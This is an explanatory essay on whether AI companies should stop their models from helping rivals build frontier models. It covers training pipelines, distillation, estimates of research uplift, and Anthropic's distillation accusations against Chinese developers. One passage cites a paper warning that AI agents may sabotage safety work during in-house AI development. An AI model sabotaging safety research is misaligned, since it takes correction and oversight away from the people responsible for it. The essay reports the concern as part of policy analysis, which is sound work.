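# AI models that help build other AI models: the catastrophic-risk argument and what developers owe

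## How one AI model can help build another, and why some see a danger

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants, can help build another by writing the software that trains it or producing text from which it learns. Some AI companies and researchers worry that such help will speed up the development of dangerous models without adequate protections. Whether companies should therefore restrict the help their models give became a public dispute in June 2026, when Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model with limits on its use for developing the most advanced language models. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that a backlash from researchers began within hours.

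The *supplying developer* is the company whose model gives the help. The *receiving developer* is an outside organisation that uses that model to build one of its own. A *frontier model* is among the most capable in existence at the time, which is roughly how Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses the term. A model can lose this status within a year or two, without changing, as more capable ones appear.

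### How developers make a large language model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that turn text into a prediction of the next *token* (a word or a piece of one). Training adjusts those numbers to improve the predictions. Most companies publish little about how they train their models, but the Allen Institute for AI published nearly everything about its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the stages of training in enough detail to follow. The larger Olmo 3 model has 32 billion parameters and was never near the frontier, so a frontier developer's costs will be much higher.

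Building a model begins with data. The team cleaned a pool of about 9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, computer code and other text, then drew a training mix of just under 6 trillion tokens from it. Another model can help by writing the filtering code, sorting documents by topic and quality, or writing new text. Anthropic trained Claude Fable 5 partly on synthetic data, which is text that other models generated.

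*Pretraining* takes most of the computing. The training software runs through the data mix and adjusts the weights to predict each next token. For Olmo 3 this took a little over six weeks, first on 512 and then on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips. A thousand chips have to work as one machine, so engineers write software that divides the job among them, passes results back and forth, and restarts the run after a crash. Even with good software, the 32-billion-parameter run used only about 41% of the chips' theoretical capacity for arithmetic. Developers get more training from the same hardware if a model writes them better versions of this software or better *kernels*, the small programs that carry out a single mathematical operation quickly on a particular chip. A capable model could also help design the chips, though that gain would arrive only once a factory had made them.

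Olmo 3 then went through a shorter stage, midtraining, on 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and question-answering. This took about a day and a half and raised the model's composite mathematics score from 48 to 70. Because a small amount of well-chosen text can improve a model this much, a developer might want another model to write some.

A model that has only been pretrained continues whatever text it receives and does not reliably answer questions. *Post-training* turns it into an assistant. The Olmo team started with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good example answers. They then used preference tuning, which trains the model on pairs of answers to favour the better one. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers, a checker scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely.

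Post-training took about nine days and drew much of its training data from other organisations' models. For one large set of programming problems, QwQ-32B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, wrote up to 16 solutions to each problem, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote tests, and the team kept the solutions that passed. DeepSeek R1, another Chinese model, wrote reasoning and answers for the chat prompts. The team built the preference pairs by taking the better answer from a large model in Alibaba's Qwen 3 family and the worse one from a tiny model in the same family.

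Throughout this process, developers test trial models to choose their data and settings. This evaluation used 10 to 20% of the team's computing while they developed the post-training recipe. Another model can write the test questions, run the trials or mark the answers. A language model already acts as judge in AlpacaEval, one of the benchmarks the team used.

The whole 32-billion-parameter run took about 56 days and would cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. But Ettinger and colleagues make clear that they were applying a recipe they had already developed on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer. The figures exclude the research behind that recipe, where an able assistant may also save a good deal of time in designing experiments, running them and working out what went wrong.

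### Three forms of help

A supplying developer's model can help with engineering and research as a colleague would. It writes training code, looks for the fault that crashed a run, proposes an experiment or analyses its result. Nothing it writes has to enter the new model's training data. Good engineering can make training much faster. When the Olmo team moved supervised fine-tuning to a different codebase, it processed text eight times as fast, and a rework of its reinforcement learning made that stage four times as fast. Anthropic's restriction on frontier development covers this form of help, and the company's examples are pretraining pipelines, the infrastructure for training across many chips, and chip design. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, preserved the original wording, in which Anthropic cited "the ability of recent models to accelerate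 their own development".

*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. The developer doesn't have to ask the other model about AI. It can train on answers to questions about algebra or contract law, if those are the abilities it wants. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller and cheaper ones, and Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls the method legitimate for this purpose. Ettinger and colleagues think the small Qwen 3 models beat the team's own 7-billion-parameter model on knowledge tasks mainly because of distillation from Qwen's largest model. The dispute is over competitors distilling a model against its supplier's terms.

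Olmo 3 was also trained on answers from other organisations' models, but those models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, are *open-weight*, which means anyone can download their trained parameters and run them. (A fully open model such as Olmo 3 also comes with its training data and code.) Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, its maker cannot see or refuse the requests they give it.

A model can also supply scores, tests or practice tasks for a new model that produces its own answers. GPT-4.1's tests for the Olmo programming problems are a small example. Anthropic alleges that the Chinese company DeepSeek had Claude mark answers against rubrics, so that Claude in effect provided the reward in reinforcement learning, and that developers also seek to generate tens of thousands of training tasks. A score carries less information than a full answer, but a model that learns from scores does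 not have to imitate existing answers and may end up better at the task than its grader. Anthropic counts grading as distillation, and one account can be used for both copying answers and grading, but evidence that copying works does not show whether grading does.

### Cases that the argument does not cover

A company can also use its own model to build its successor, without helping any outsider. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) warns that in this case staff may lose track of how their own systems were developed, AI agents may sabotage safety work, and capabilities may grow faster than governments notice. The paper proposes oversight inside the company, disclosure to governments and better security, none of which a limit on customers would provide. Goldman quotes Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, criticizing Anthropic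 for continuing to use its top model for frontier research while hindering others who try to do such research.

A thief who copies a model's weights, or parameters, has the model itself and can run it without the supplier's filters, so the defence against theft is computer security. Publishing the weights gives everyone the same access, and the publisher cannot take it back.

A company can speed up its rivals without giving them anything. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic says that its commercial success draws investment into AI and that its orders for computing increase the supply. The same passage also lists distillation, leaks of intellectual property and rivals who learn by studying Claude. It does not mention customers who use Claude to write training code, which Anthropic restricted four months later.

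### The argument in five premises

*Commensurate safeguards* are protections in proportion to a model's dangers, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon needs stronger ones than a model that could not. A *threat model* describes how a particular actor could use a particular capability to cause a particular harm. In one of Anthropic's threat models, individuals or small groups with limited resources use an AI model to gain access to chemical or biological weapons. "Powerful AI in the wrong hands" is too vague to be a threat model because it doesn't specify who the actor is, what the AI lets them do, or what harm follows.

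The argument then runs:

1. Help from the supplying developer's model speeds up receiving developers materially.
2. Some of those receiving developers would build models capable of catastrophe without commensurate safeguards.
3. Speeding them up raises the total risk of catastrophe.
4. Restricting the help would lower that risk at an acceptable cost.
5. A developer that can lower the risk of catastrophe at an acceptable cost ought to do so.

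Therefore the supplying developer ought to restrict the help.

Anthropic is the company best known for acting on the argument's conclusion, but it has not asserted all of the premises. Its own statement is shorter and more tentative. In February it wrote that it may be accelerating developers whose systems pose similar risks "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards", which is close to a hedged version of premises 1 and 2. On premise 3, it wrote that it isn't obvious whether faster AI development raises or lowers risk overall. The June system card (the safety document released with Fable 5) still described the severity of the risk as uncertain.

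The conclusion follows from premises 4 and 5. The first three premises are the reasons for believing premise 4, so the argument depends on all five.

Premise 1 fails, and a restriction prevents very little, if the receiving developer is short of chips rather than code or could get nearly the same help from another company's model. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* raises a similar doubt about DeepSeek, whose alleged 150,000 exchanges with Claude are few for language-model training.

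Even if the help is real, premise 2 is false if it goes only to developers who protect their models as well as the supplier does, or whose models could play no part in a catastrophe. The only remaining concern is then ordinary competition. Anthropic maintains that models built through illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. This supports premise 2 for one form of help, but it is a prediction from a company with a commercial interest in the answer.

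Premise 3 does not follow from premise 2. A careless developer could arrive sooner without leaving the world worse off, if the same spread of capability strengthens defences against misuse or keeps power from concentrating in a few companies. Clymer and colleagues accept that spreading AI capabilities in general could have both effects, but they favour caution once models can improve rapidly to the point of causing extreme catastrophes.

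Premise 4 depends on practical matters. A filter that stops honest researchers but not determined rivals does a lot of harm and achieves little. Anthropic at first applied the restriction on Fable without telling users. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in June 2026, describes safety researchers who hesitated to use Fable at all because they could not tell whether their work would trigger the restriction.

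Someone who accepts all of that can still reject premise 5. They might think that whoever builds the dangerous model bears the responsibility for it, or that a private company has no right to decide how fast its competitors may go.

Moderate doubts about each premise also add up. A reader who thinks each premise is 80% likely, assuming the earlier ones are true, should think it only about 33% likely that all five are true. A defender of the argument could reply that a modest chance of preventing a catastrophe is reason enough to act. That may be right, but it is a different and more demanding version of premise 5, and the defender would have to argue for it separately.

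The catastrophic-risk argument may be stronger for some forms of help than for others. For example, engineering help might speed rivals up a great deal while grading hardly matters, or open-weight models might make it pointless to restrict distillation while restricting engineering help still does some good. Even if the argument fails, a company may have other reasons to restrict help. Anthropic's terms of service already forbid customers to use Claude to develop competing models, and the company could enforce them for commercial reasons alone.

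## How much a model speeds up another developer's work

Premise 1 is that help from a supplying developer's model materially speeds up receiving developers. Researchers call this *uplift*, meaning how much faster or better someone works with a model than without it. Uplift can mean that a programmer finishes a task in less time, an engineer writes more code in a month, or a company builds a better model sooner. The catastrophic-risk argument depends on companies building dangerous models sooner, which hardly any studies measure directly.

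A model can speed up individual tasks a great deal while speeding up a company's overall work much less. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic separates the engineering that goes into a frontier model, such as writing code and setting up infrastructure, from the research. A model that is excellent at engineering but poor at research will make the engineering much faster and leave the research about as slow as before.

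### From faster tasks to faster progress

Suppose that a model makes a share *f* of a team's work *s* times as fast and doesn't help with the rest. The faster part now takes *f*/*s* of the original time, while the rest still takes 1 − *f*. The overall speed-up is therefore

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

Computer engineers know this formula as Amdahl's law. If the model makes 60% of the work five times as fast, the team needs 0.40 + 0.12 = 0.52 of the time it used to need, so it works 1.92 times as fast. Even if the model did its 60% instantly, the team would work only 2.5 times as fast, because the other 40% would take as long as before.

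A team also needs chips on which to run experiments, and an assistant that writes code faster does not supply them. Economists often model such a case with a *Cobb-Douglas* function, which raises each input to a power and multiplies the results. If progress depends equally on labour and compute, then

progress = labour^0.5 × compute^0.5

If compute stays the same, making labour 1.92 times as productive speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.39, the square root of 1.92. Twelve months of work then takes about 8.7 months, so a fivefold gain on most of the tasks saves a little over three months. These inputs are illustrative, and the result changes a good deal with the exponent, which is 0.5 here.

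### How far compute limits the gain

One way to estimate the exponent is to look at budgets. A company that spends its money where it helps most will spend on each input in proportion to that input's exponent. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) rely on this standard result in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, and cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. With a labour exponent of one third, the 1.92 in the worked case becomes 1.24, and twelve months' work takes nearly ten months.

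Kwa (2026) uses a higher exponent for labour, 0.55, which he takes from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt. This would reduce the twelve months to about 8.4. Kwa works at METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, but he presents his analysis as his own opinion and notes that some colleagues disagree.

People also disagree about how well researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. A team with plenty of time and few chips might design smaller experiments or think harder before running one, or it might just wait. The table shows how much faster progress becomes under different assumptions, with compute held fixed and labour and compute equally important at the start.

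| Researchers' speed | Poor substitutes | Cobb-Douglas | Perfect substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.92 times | 1.32 | 1.39 | 1.46 |
| 3 times | 1.50 | 1.73 | 2.00 |
| 10 times | 1.82 | 3.16 | 5.50 |

("Poor substitutes" means an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, where Cobb-Douglas has an elasticity of 1. At 0.5, progress can never more than double, however fast the researchers work.)

The assumptions give nearly the same answer when the speed-up is modest, but different answers once AI does most of the research. The dispute therefore matters much less for estimating how much current models help a rival than for assessing the risk of a runaway acceleration.

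The evidence doesn't settle how well labour and experimental compute substitute for each other. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate this from changes in the relative prices of the two, but Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. A better study would give research teams random amounts of staff and compute, but it would be expensive.

Experiments use a lot of chips. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and experiments took the rest. Estimates for Chinese companies and for the Olmo 3 models are similar. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives another small sign that chips are scarce. In August 2026 the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and over the following week the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class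 models fell by 59%. Other projects took up most of the freed capacity, so the total hardly changed, which suggests that OpenAI's researchers had more experiments waiting than chips to run them on.

Better software and better training methods can partly make up for a shortage of chips. The gains from software are limited. The largest Olmo 3 run reached 41% of theoretical chip capacity, so even perfect software could make pretraining at most about 2.4 times as fast. Better training methods can bring larger gains. Cunningham and colleagues report that algorithmic progress cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. If AI models speed up the discovery of such methods, compute limits the gain less than the worked case implies. But researchers usually have to run experiments to find these methods, and the experiments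 also need chips.

### Programmers in trials and at work

In early 2025, METR ran a trial with experienced open-source developers, randomly assigning their coding issues to be done with or without AI. AI made the developers 19% slower, though they thought it had made them about 20% faster.

That slowdown result is now out of date. The trial used models from the era of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Kwa attributes the developers' misjudgement partly to inexperience with the tools. Kwa says METR could not repeat the experiment later because developers had come to prefer working with AI so strongly. METR instead surveyed technical workers in 2026, and they reported becoming 1.4 to 2 times as productive. The trial is still a good reason to be wary of such reports, because its participants thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

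*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used records to follow 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged *pull requests* per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues usually review before it is merged. The study compared each developer's monthly output before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. This kept a busy season for the whole company from being counted as an effect of the tools.

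Output rose by about 12% when a developer first started using AI and kept rising with use, but it took about nine months to roughly double. The company came close to its target in the tenth month. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the increase. The added pull requests were larger than before, so developers did not raise their output by splitting work into smaller pieces.

This is strong evidence that sustained use of AI raises an engineer's output. The size of the effect is less certain because developers chose when to start and how much to use the tools, and those who started early were already unusually productive. The company also paid for unlimited AI use, so He and colleagues regard their result as an upper bound for the industry.

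The extra code then had to be reviewed, and the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. Automated reviewers took over much of the checking, and the people who still reviewed code increasingly approved it without comment. The rate at which the company had to undo changes stayed flat, so quality did not obviously collapse. Anthropic also found that human review had become the constraint once Claude was writing more of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. In terms of Amdahl's law, *s* had become large, and the remaining 1 − *f* was starting to account for most of the total time.

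### Open-ended research

Programming is easy to measure because a test can often show whether the code works. AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out long tasks by themselves) already do well on research problems with a clear score, such as training a small language model as fast as possible. But nobody can write an automatic test for whether a research question is worth asking or whether an idea has failed and the team should start again.

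Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this harder kind of work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model's incoming data has drifted from what the model was built for. The team gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and separate credits for chips. The papers' original authors then reviewed what the agents wrote.

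They rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. Yet the agents had done all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and they needed human help with only one technical fault, in the software that ran them. Most of the collaborators the team surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix.

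The agents showed poor judgement. They started with sensible ideas, tested them on small or artificial datasets, and dropped the ambitious ones within ten hours. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents left more than half of their budget for model use unspent. Their own AI reviewers rejected draft after draft, often for the same reasons the human experts later gave, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.

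Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written what they were reading. A partial repeat with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in different agent software produced much the same failures, so the problem probably isn't specific to one model. Kirgis and colleagues planned to test Fable 5 and Opus 5 next, and newer models may well do better. An Anthropic comparison of research decisions, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, gives some evidence of this. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, beat human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. However, making a good decision at one point in a project is easier than making good decisions for a week.

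The failure matters less for premise 1 than it might seem, because Kirgis and colleagues tested whether an agent could replace a research team, and a receiving developer usually has its own researchers. They can choose the question, notice that an approach is hopeless and leave the engineering to the agent. Kirgis and colleagues also point out that nobody knows how much of frontier development depends on open-ended research and how much on steadily improving a known score. The more it depends on improving a known score, the more current agents can help.

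### What Anthropic and OpenAI report about themselves

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa estimated what this might mean for research, assuming that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI did nothing for the other half. Under a Cobb-Douglas model, each researcher would then get through about 2.83 times as much research (the square root of eight).

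Kwa's estimate stays surprisingly close to 2.8 across a wide range of assumptions about how well code can substitute for other work. If it substitutes badly, researchers would move their time out of coding and into whatever was holding them up, so they could have produced eight times as much code only if coding itself had become perhaps 23 times faster. If it substitutes well, they would spend nearly all their time coding, and a much smaller speed-up in coding would explain the same increase.

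His calculation also exposes a weakness in Amdahl's law, which assumes that a team keeps doing the same mix of work. On that assumption, a team that spent half its time coding could never produce more than twice as much code. If Anthropic's count is right, its staff must now produce far more code relative to their other work, and their real gain depends on how useful the extra code is.

Some of the extra code may be padding. In METR's early trial, developers wrote more lines per issue when they could use AI, plausibly 1.22 to 2.57 times as many. If Kwa discounts Anthropic's figure by a factor of 1.83, a rough central value, and assumes that AI speeds up routine code more than critical code, his estimate falls to between 1.84 and 2.08. Researchers may also write tools they would never have bothered with before, because writing them has become easy and fun. Kwa's best guess after considering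 these doubts is around 2.5.

Anthropic's account of its overall pace is more modest. The Mythos Preview system card put the acceleration "well short of" a sustained doubling of the company's AI progress and said it was concentrated in engineering execution. The two claims can both be true. With Kwa's exponent of 0.55 for labour, a researcher uplift of 2.83 speeds up overall research and development by a factor of only about 1.77. Researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive to double the overall pace. Anthropic hasn't published the method behind its claim, so outsiders can't check whether this explains the difference. The claim also doesn't show that the help is small, since a 77% rise in a company's overall pace would be material on almost any reading of premise 1.

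In September 2026 Anthropic published a new measure, the R&D Automation Index. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the company used Slack messages and other work records to grade its AI research and development on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human in the loop. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. The share of work at AL4 rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

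The index records who does the work, so it gives a rough idea of *f* but doesn't measure *s*. If a person spends as long supervising and correcting an agent as they would have spent on the task, the index goes up but the company goes no faster. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, nevertheless called the index the clearest indication yet that AI can speed up the development of future models.

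OpenAI's figures offer limited evidence of the speedup. By mid-August 2026, its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Agents had become more successful at tasks of several lengths since January, but people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. High-level planning was still a minimal share of what the agents wrote. Researchers were also running more experiments each than at any time since January 2025, though OpenAI notes that its supply of chips had grown too, so the increase can't all be attributed to AI. The company expects the pace of progress to lag behind these figures.

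### METR's review of Anthropic's evidence

Companies also use evidence of this kind to argue that their models are safe. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees about whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

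METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found the survey weak. The lowest probability employees could choose was "<50% chance", so someone who put the risk at 45% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at zero. Employees learned from the survey's title and introduction that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and one table asked about capabilities that the company did not expect to see. Five employees at first gave answers that implied more risk. Anthropic contacted them afterwards and reported that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR objected to Anthropic counting the missing answer as a no.

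METR made a more basic objection, which bears directly on premise 1. Showing that a model cannot fully automate AI research does not rule out a dramatic speedup. If AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results, while people only chose the direction, progress could become much faster. By Amdahl's law, if people kept 10% of the work and AI did the rest almost instantly, the team could work up to ten times as fast, unless chips or something else limited it.

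METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, largely because of evidence from outside the report. METR had its own test results, and months of public use had produced no credible account of the model automating a dangerous field of science. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review, but it allowed the criticism to be published without redactions. METR wants future reviews to have no such veto.

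### Whether the gains could feed on themselves

Faster research produces better models, which may speed up research again. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop would become a *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which progress keeps getting faster even if a company adds no staff or chips. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7 on this index.

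They assume that 1% more research effort eventually makes training methods about 1% more efficient, because both effort and efficiency have roughly tripled each year. They estimate from the past relation between compute and ability that 1% more efficiency adds about 0.065 of a point to the index. The loop keeps accelerating only if that gain raises research effort by more than 1%, so a full point must raise it by more than about 15%.

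Cunningham and colleagues then check this against experience. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff later estimated that AI made them about four times as productive, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. Even that estimate works out to only about 9% a point, compounded over 16 points, which is below the threshold. At 15% a point, researchers would have become more than nine times as productive.

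Cunningham and colleagues treat this result as a rough estimate. They have almost no direct evidence on how much a point of ability adds to research effort, and they expect the figure to rise as models improve. AI may also make the easy improvements quickly and then slow down.

Premise 1 doesn't depend on the acceleration sustaining itself. A speed-up that stops growing can still get the receiving developer to a dangerous model three months early. In any case, a company that rents someone else's model is only partly inside the feedback loop, because its discoveries improve the model it uses only if they reach the supplier or if it builds a better model and switches to it.

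### Developers with less compute and weaker tools

None of these studies measures how much a frontier model speeds up an outside AI developer with fewer chips and weaker tools than the model's supplier, so any estimate for a typical developer that receives such a model is an extrapolation. The study by He and colleagues covered an ordinary software company. Kirgis and colleagues studied agents working without a research team, and the figures from Anthropic and OpenAI describe two of the world's best-equipped developers.

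Outside developers would probably gain less. The median researcher at OpenAI now uses more than $600 of model output a day at customer prices, or about $150,000 over 250 working days. The heaviest tenth use more than $7,000 a day. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. Few outside developers could afford this. They may also lack the software that lets an agent start an experiment, read the logs and fix what went wrong. OpenAI says its agents are especially good at troubleshooting its own research infrastructure, and an outsider would have to build an equivalent. At the company He and colleagues studied, the gains were concentrated in newer code and barely appeared in old code, so a developer with a messy codebase might gain little at first.

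A shortage of chips delays experiments, and it could also mean that a small developer gains less than a large one from the same training method. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that better training methods have helped large models more than small ones. For pretraining, one estimate puts the annual improvement at 2.5 times at frontier scale and 1.5 times at small scale.

But a developer that is catching up may need a different kind of help. If others have already published much of the method for building a capable model, the developer can follow it, but it still has to get the training code working, keep a large run from crashing and find out why its results fall short. Current agents do this kind of work best, so *f* in the formula may be higher for a follower than for Anthropic. A company with plenty of chips and few experienced engineers would gain the most.

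Suppose again that the model makes people 1.92 times as productive. If a developer is so short of chips that labour has an exponent of only 0.2, twelve months' work still takes about ten and a half months, a saving of about six weeks. For a developer with ample chips but too few engineers, where the exponent is 0.7, the same work takes a little over seven and a half months, which saves more than four.

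Premise 1 is therefore fairly well supported for developers that already have the chips and some competent researchers, and doubtful for those that do not. Even a saving of four months is relative to having no AI help, rather than to using another company's model.

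## Training a rival model on another model's answers

A developer that distils another company's model uses that company's chips to produce training data. In his newsletter Interconnects, Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, calls distillation a shortcut to more compute. The Olmo team used cloud credits and millions of chip-hours on a supercomputer to generate training text. So premise 1 might hold for distillation even at companies with too few chips to gain much from engineering help.

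### Copying probabilities and copying text

The word comes from a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, in which a *student* model learns to match the probabilities of a *teacher*. A language model gives every possible next token a probability. If *p*(*v*) is the teacher's probability for token *v* and *q*(*v*) is the student's, training adjusts the student to reduce the loss

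L = −Σ *p*(*v*) log *q*(*v*)

where the sum runs over all the tokens. The loss is smallest when the two sets of probabilities are equal. Hinton and his co-authors also divided both models' raw scores by a number called the temperature before turning them into probabilities, which made the teacher's less likely choices count for more.

Suppose the text so far is "Take the tablets with" and only three words can follow.

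| Next word | Teacher's probability | Student's probability | −log of the student's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| food | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| water | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| milk | 0.05 | 0.20 | 1.61 |

Weighting the last column by the teacher's probabilities gives a loss of 0.87. If the student matched the teacher exactly, the loss would fall to its minimum, 0.75.

Lambert points out that customers of a paid service cannot use this method, because the service doesn't give them the probabilities they need. They see only the word the teacher picked. The student's loss is then the entry in the last column for that word, which is 0.69 for "food" and 1.20 for "water". Over many samples these losses average 0.87, the same as before. Training on ordinary text therefore pushes the student towards the same probabilities, but this takes many more examples, because each one shows a single choice.

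Suppliers also hide some of the text. Many models now write out their working, called a *reasoning trace*, before they answer. Google stopped showing users Gemini's traces, and Lambert thinks it probably did so for fear of distillation. Anthropic now has Claude summarise its reasoning. Lambert writes in a later note, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, that the data would be very hard to train on without the traces. Anthropic alleges that several Chinese companies obtained the traces anyway.

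### From a set of problems to a trained student

Suppose a developer's model is poor at research-level physics, a field where Lambert thinks American companies are far ahead. The developer's team first collects 100,000 problems with known answers. Lambert says finding good prompts is often the hardest part of the work today.

The team sends each problem to the teacher four times and saves the working and the answer. A program then checks each answer against the known one and discards the attempts that got it wrong. If a quarter of the attempts succeed, 100,000 solutions remain. At 10,000 tokens each, they total a billion tokens, compared with about 20 billion in Olmo 3's whole supervised fine-tuning dataset.

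Next, the team fine-tunes its own pretrained model on these solutions. For a problem *x* and a solution made up of tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, it minimises

L = −Σ log *q*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

The student is given the problem and the solution so far, and training raises the probability it assigns to the teacher's next token. The team then tests the student on problems it has never seen, to check that it has learned some physics rather than just memorised solutions.

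A student model trained only on a teacher's successful answers may not have learned to recover from its own mistakes. Reinforcement learning trains it on its own attempts, which another model's text cannot replace. Lambert says that generating these attempts takes up most of the computing used in reinforcement learning. He describes fine-tuning on a teacher's answers as the start of a long process, in which developers must generate and filter much more data before the model can compete with the best open-weight ones.

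### What the student learns

A student model easily picks up its teacher's turns of phrase. Lambert thinks some Chinese models introduce themselves as Claude because they have learned clusters of words that recur in Claude's output.

Abilities carry over less evenly. Lambert expects the largest gains where a developer has not yet built its own way of training a skill. A student can even overtake its teacher. Lambert believes Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet model was once ahead of the larger Opus largely because Anthropic had distilled Opus into it so well. But researchers have seen a teacher's answers unexpectedly make a student worse. The teams behind Olmo and OpenThoughts, another open project that trains reasoning models, found it very hard to improve their recipes by switching to the strongest teachers, and a smaller model was often a better teacher.

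That finding matters for *counterfactual uplift*, the gain over the best model the developer could use instead. If a smaller or open-weight teacher works as well as Claude, distilling Claude may add hardly anything over using that teacher, even if it helps a great deal compared with having no teacher.

Anthropic briefly describes its own distillation experiments in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). It reports that distillation can bring significant gains in reasoning, coding and tool use, with fewer exchanges than rivals have collected from Claude. It also found that a distilled model can help with dangerous biology or hacking even when the exchanges contain little about either, which it attributes to better general reasoning. These experiments bear more directly on premise 1 than anything else Anthropic has described, but the company gives no scores or sample sizes, so outsiders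 can't judge how large the gains were.

### The accusations against Chinese developers

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling Claude without permission. It counted more than 16 million exchanges (a request and its reply) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and it attributed over 13 million of those exchanges to MiniMax. Anthropic says it caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that model's release. Anthropic identified the company behind each campaign "with high confidence", using request metadata and, in some cases, what other companies had seen on their own services.

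By September the list had grown to seven companies, and some of the counts were far higher.

| Developer | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no total |
| Alibaba | not accused | over 151 million, May to July |
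| Zhipu (Z.ai) | not accused | over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | not accused | over 400,000 in 20 days |
| SenseTime | not accused | no total |

These counts don't measure how much text went into training. Anthropic says that DeepSeek and Moonshot secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and presented the replies as their own models' work, so some of the traffic served customers. Anthropic also says Moonshot kept at least some of it for training.

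Some of the companies also used Claude for engineering work. Anthropic says that Alibaba used it to develop training infrastructure and research model architecture, and that SenseTime used it to write distillation software and run training jobs. If these companies' models improved quickly, it would be hard to tell how much of the improvement came from training on Claude's answers and how much from its engineering work.

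Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026). China's commerce ministry said similar accusations from US security agencies had no factual or legal basis, and it threatened countermeasures, as The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов* reports.

In a memo on 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The memo named no companies (Defense One, 2026). The day before, a House committee had advanced a bill that would create a public list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026).

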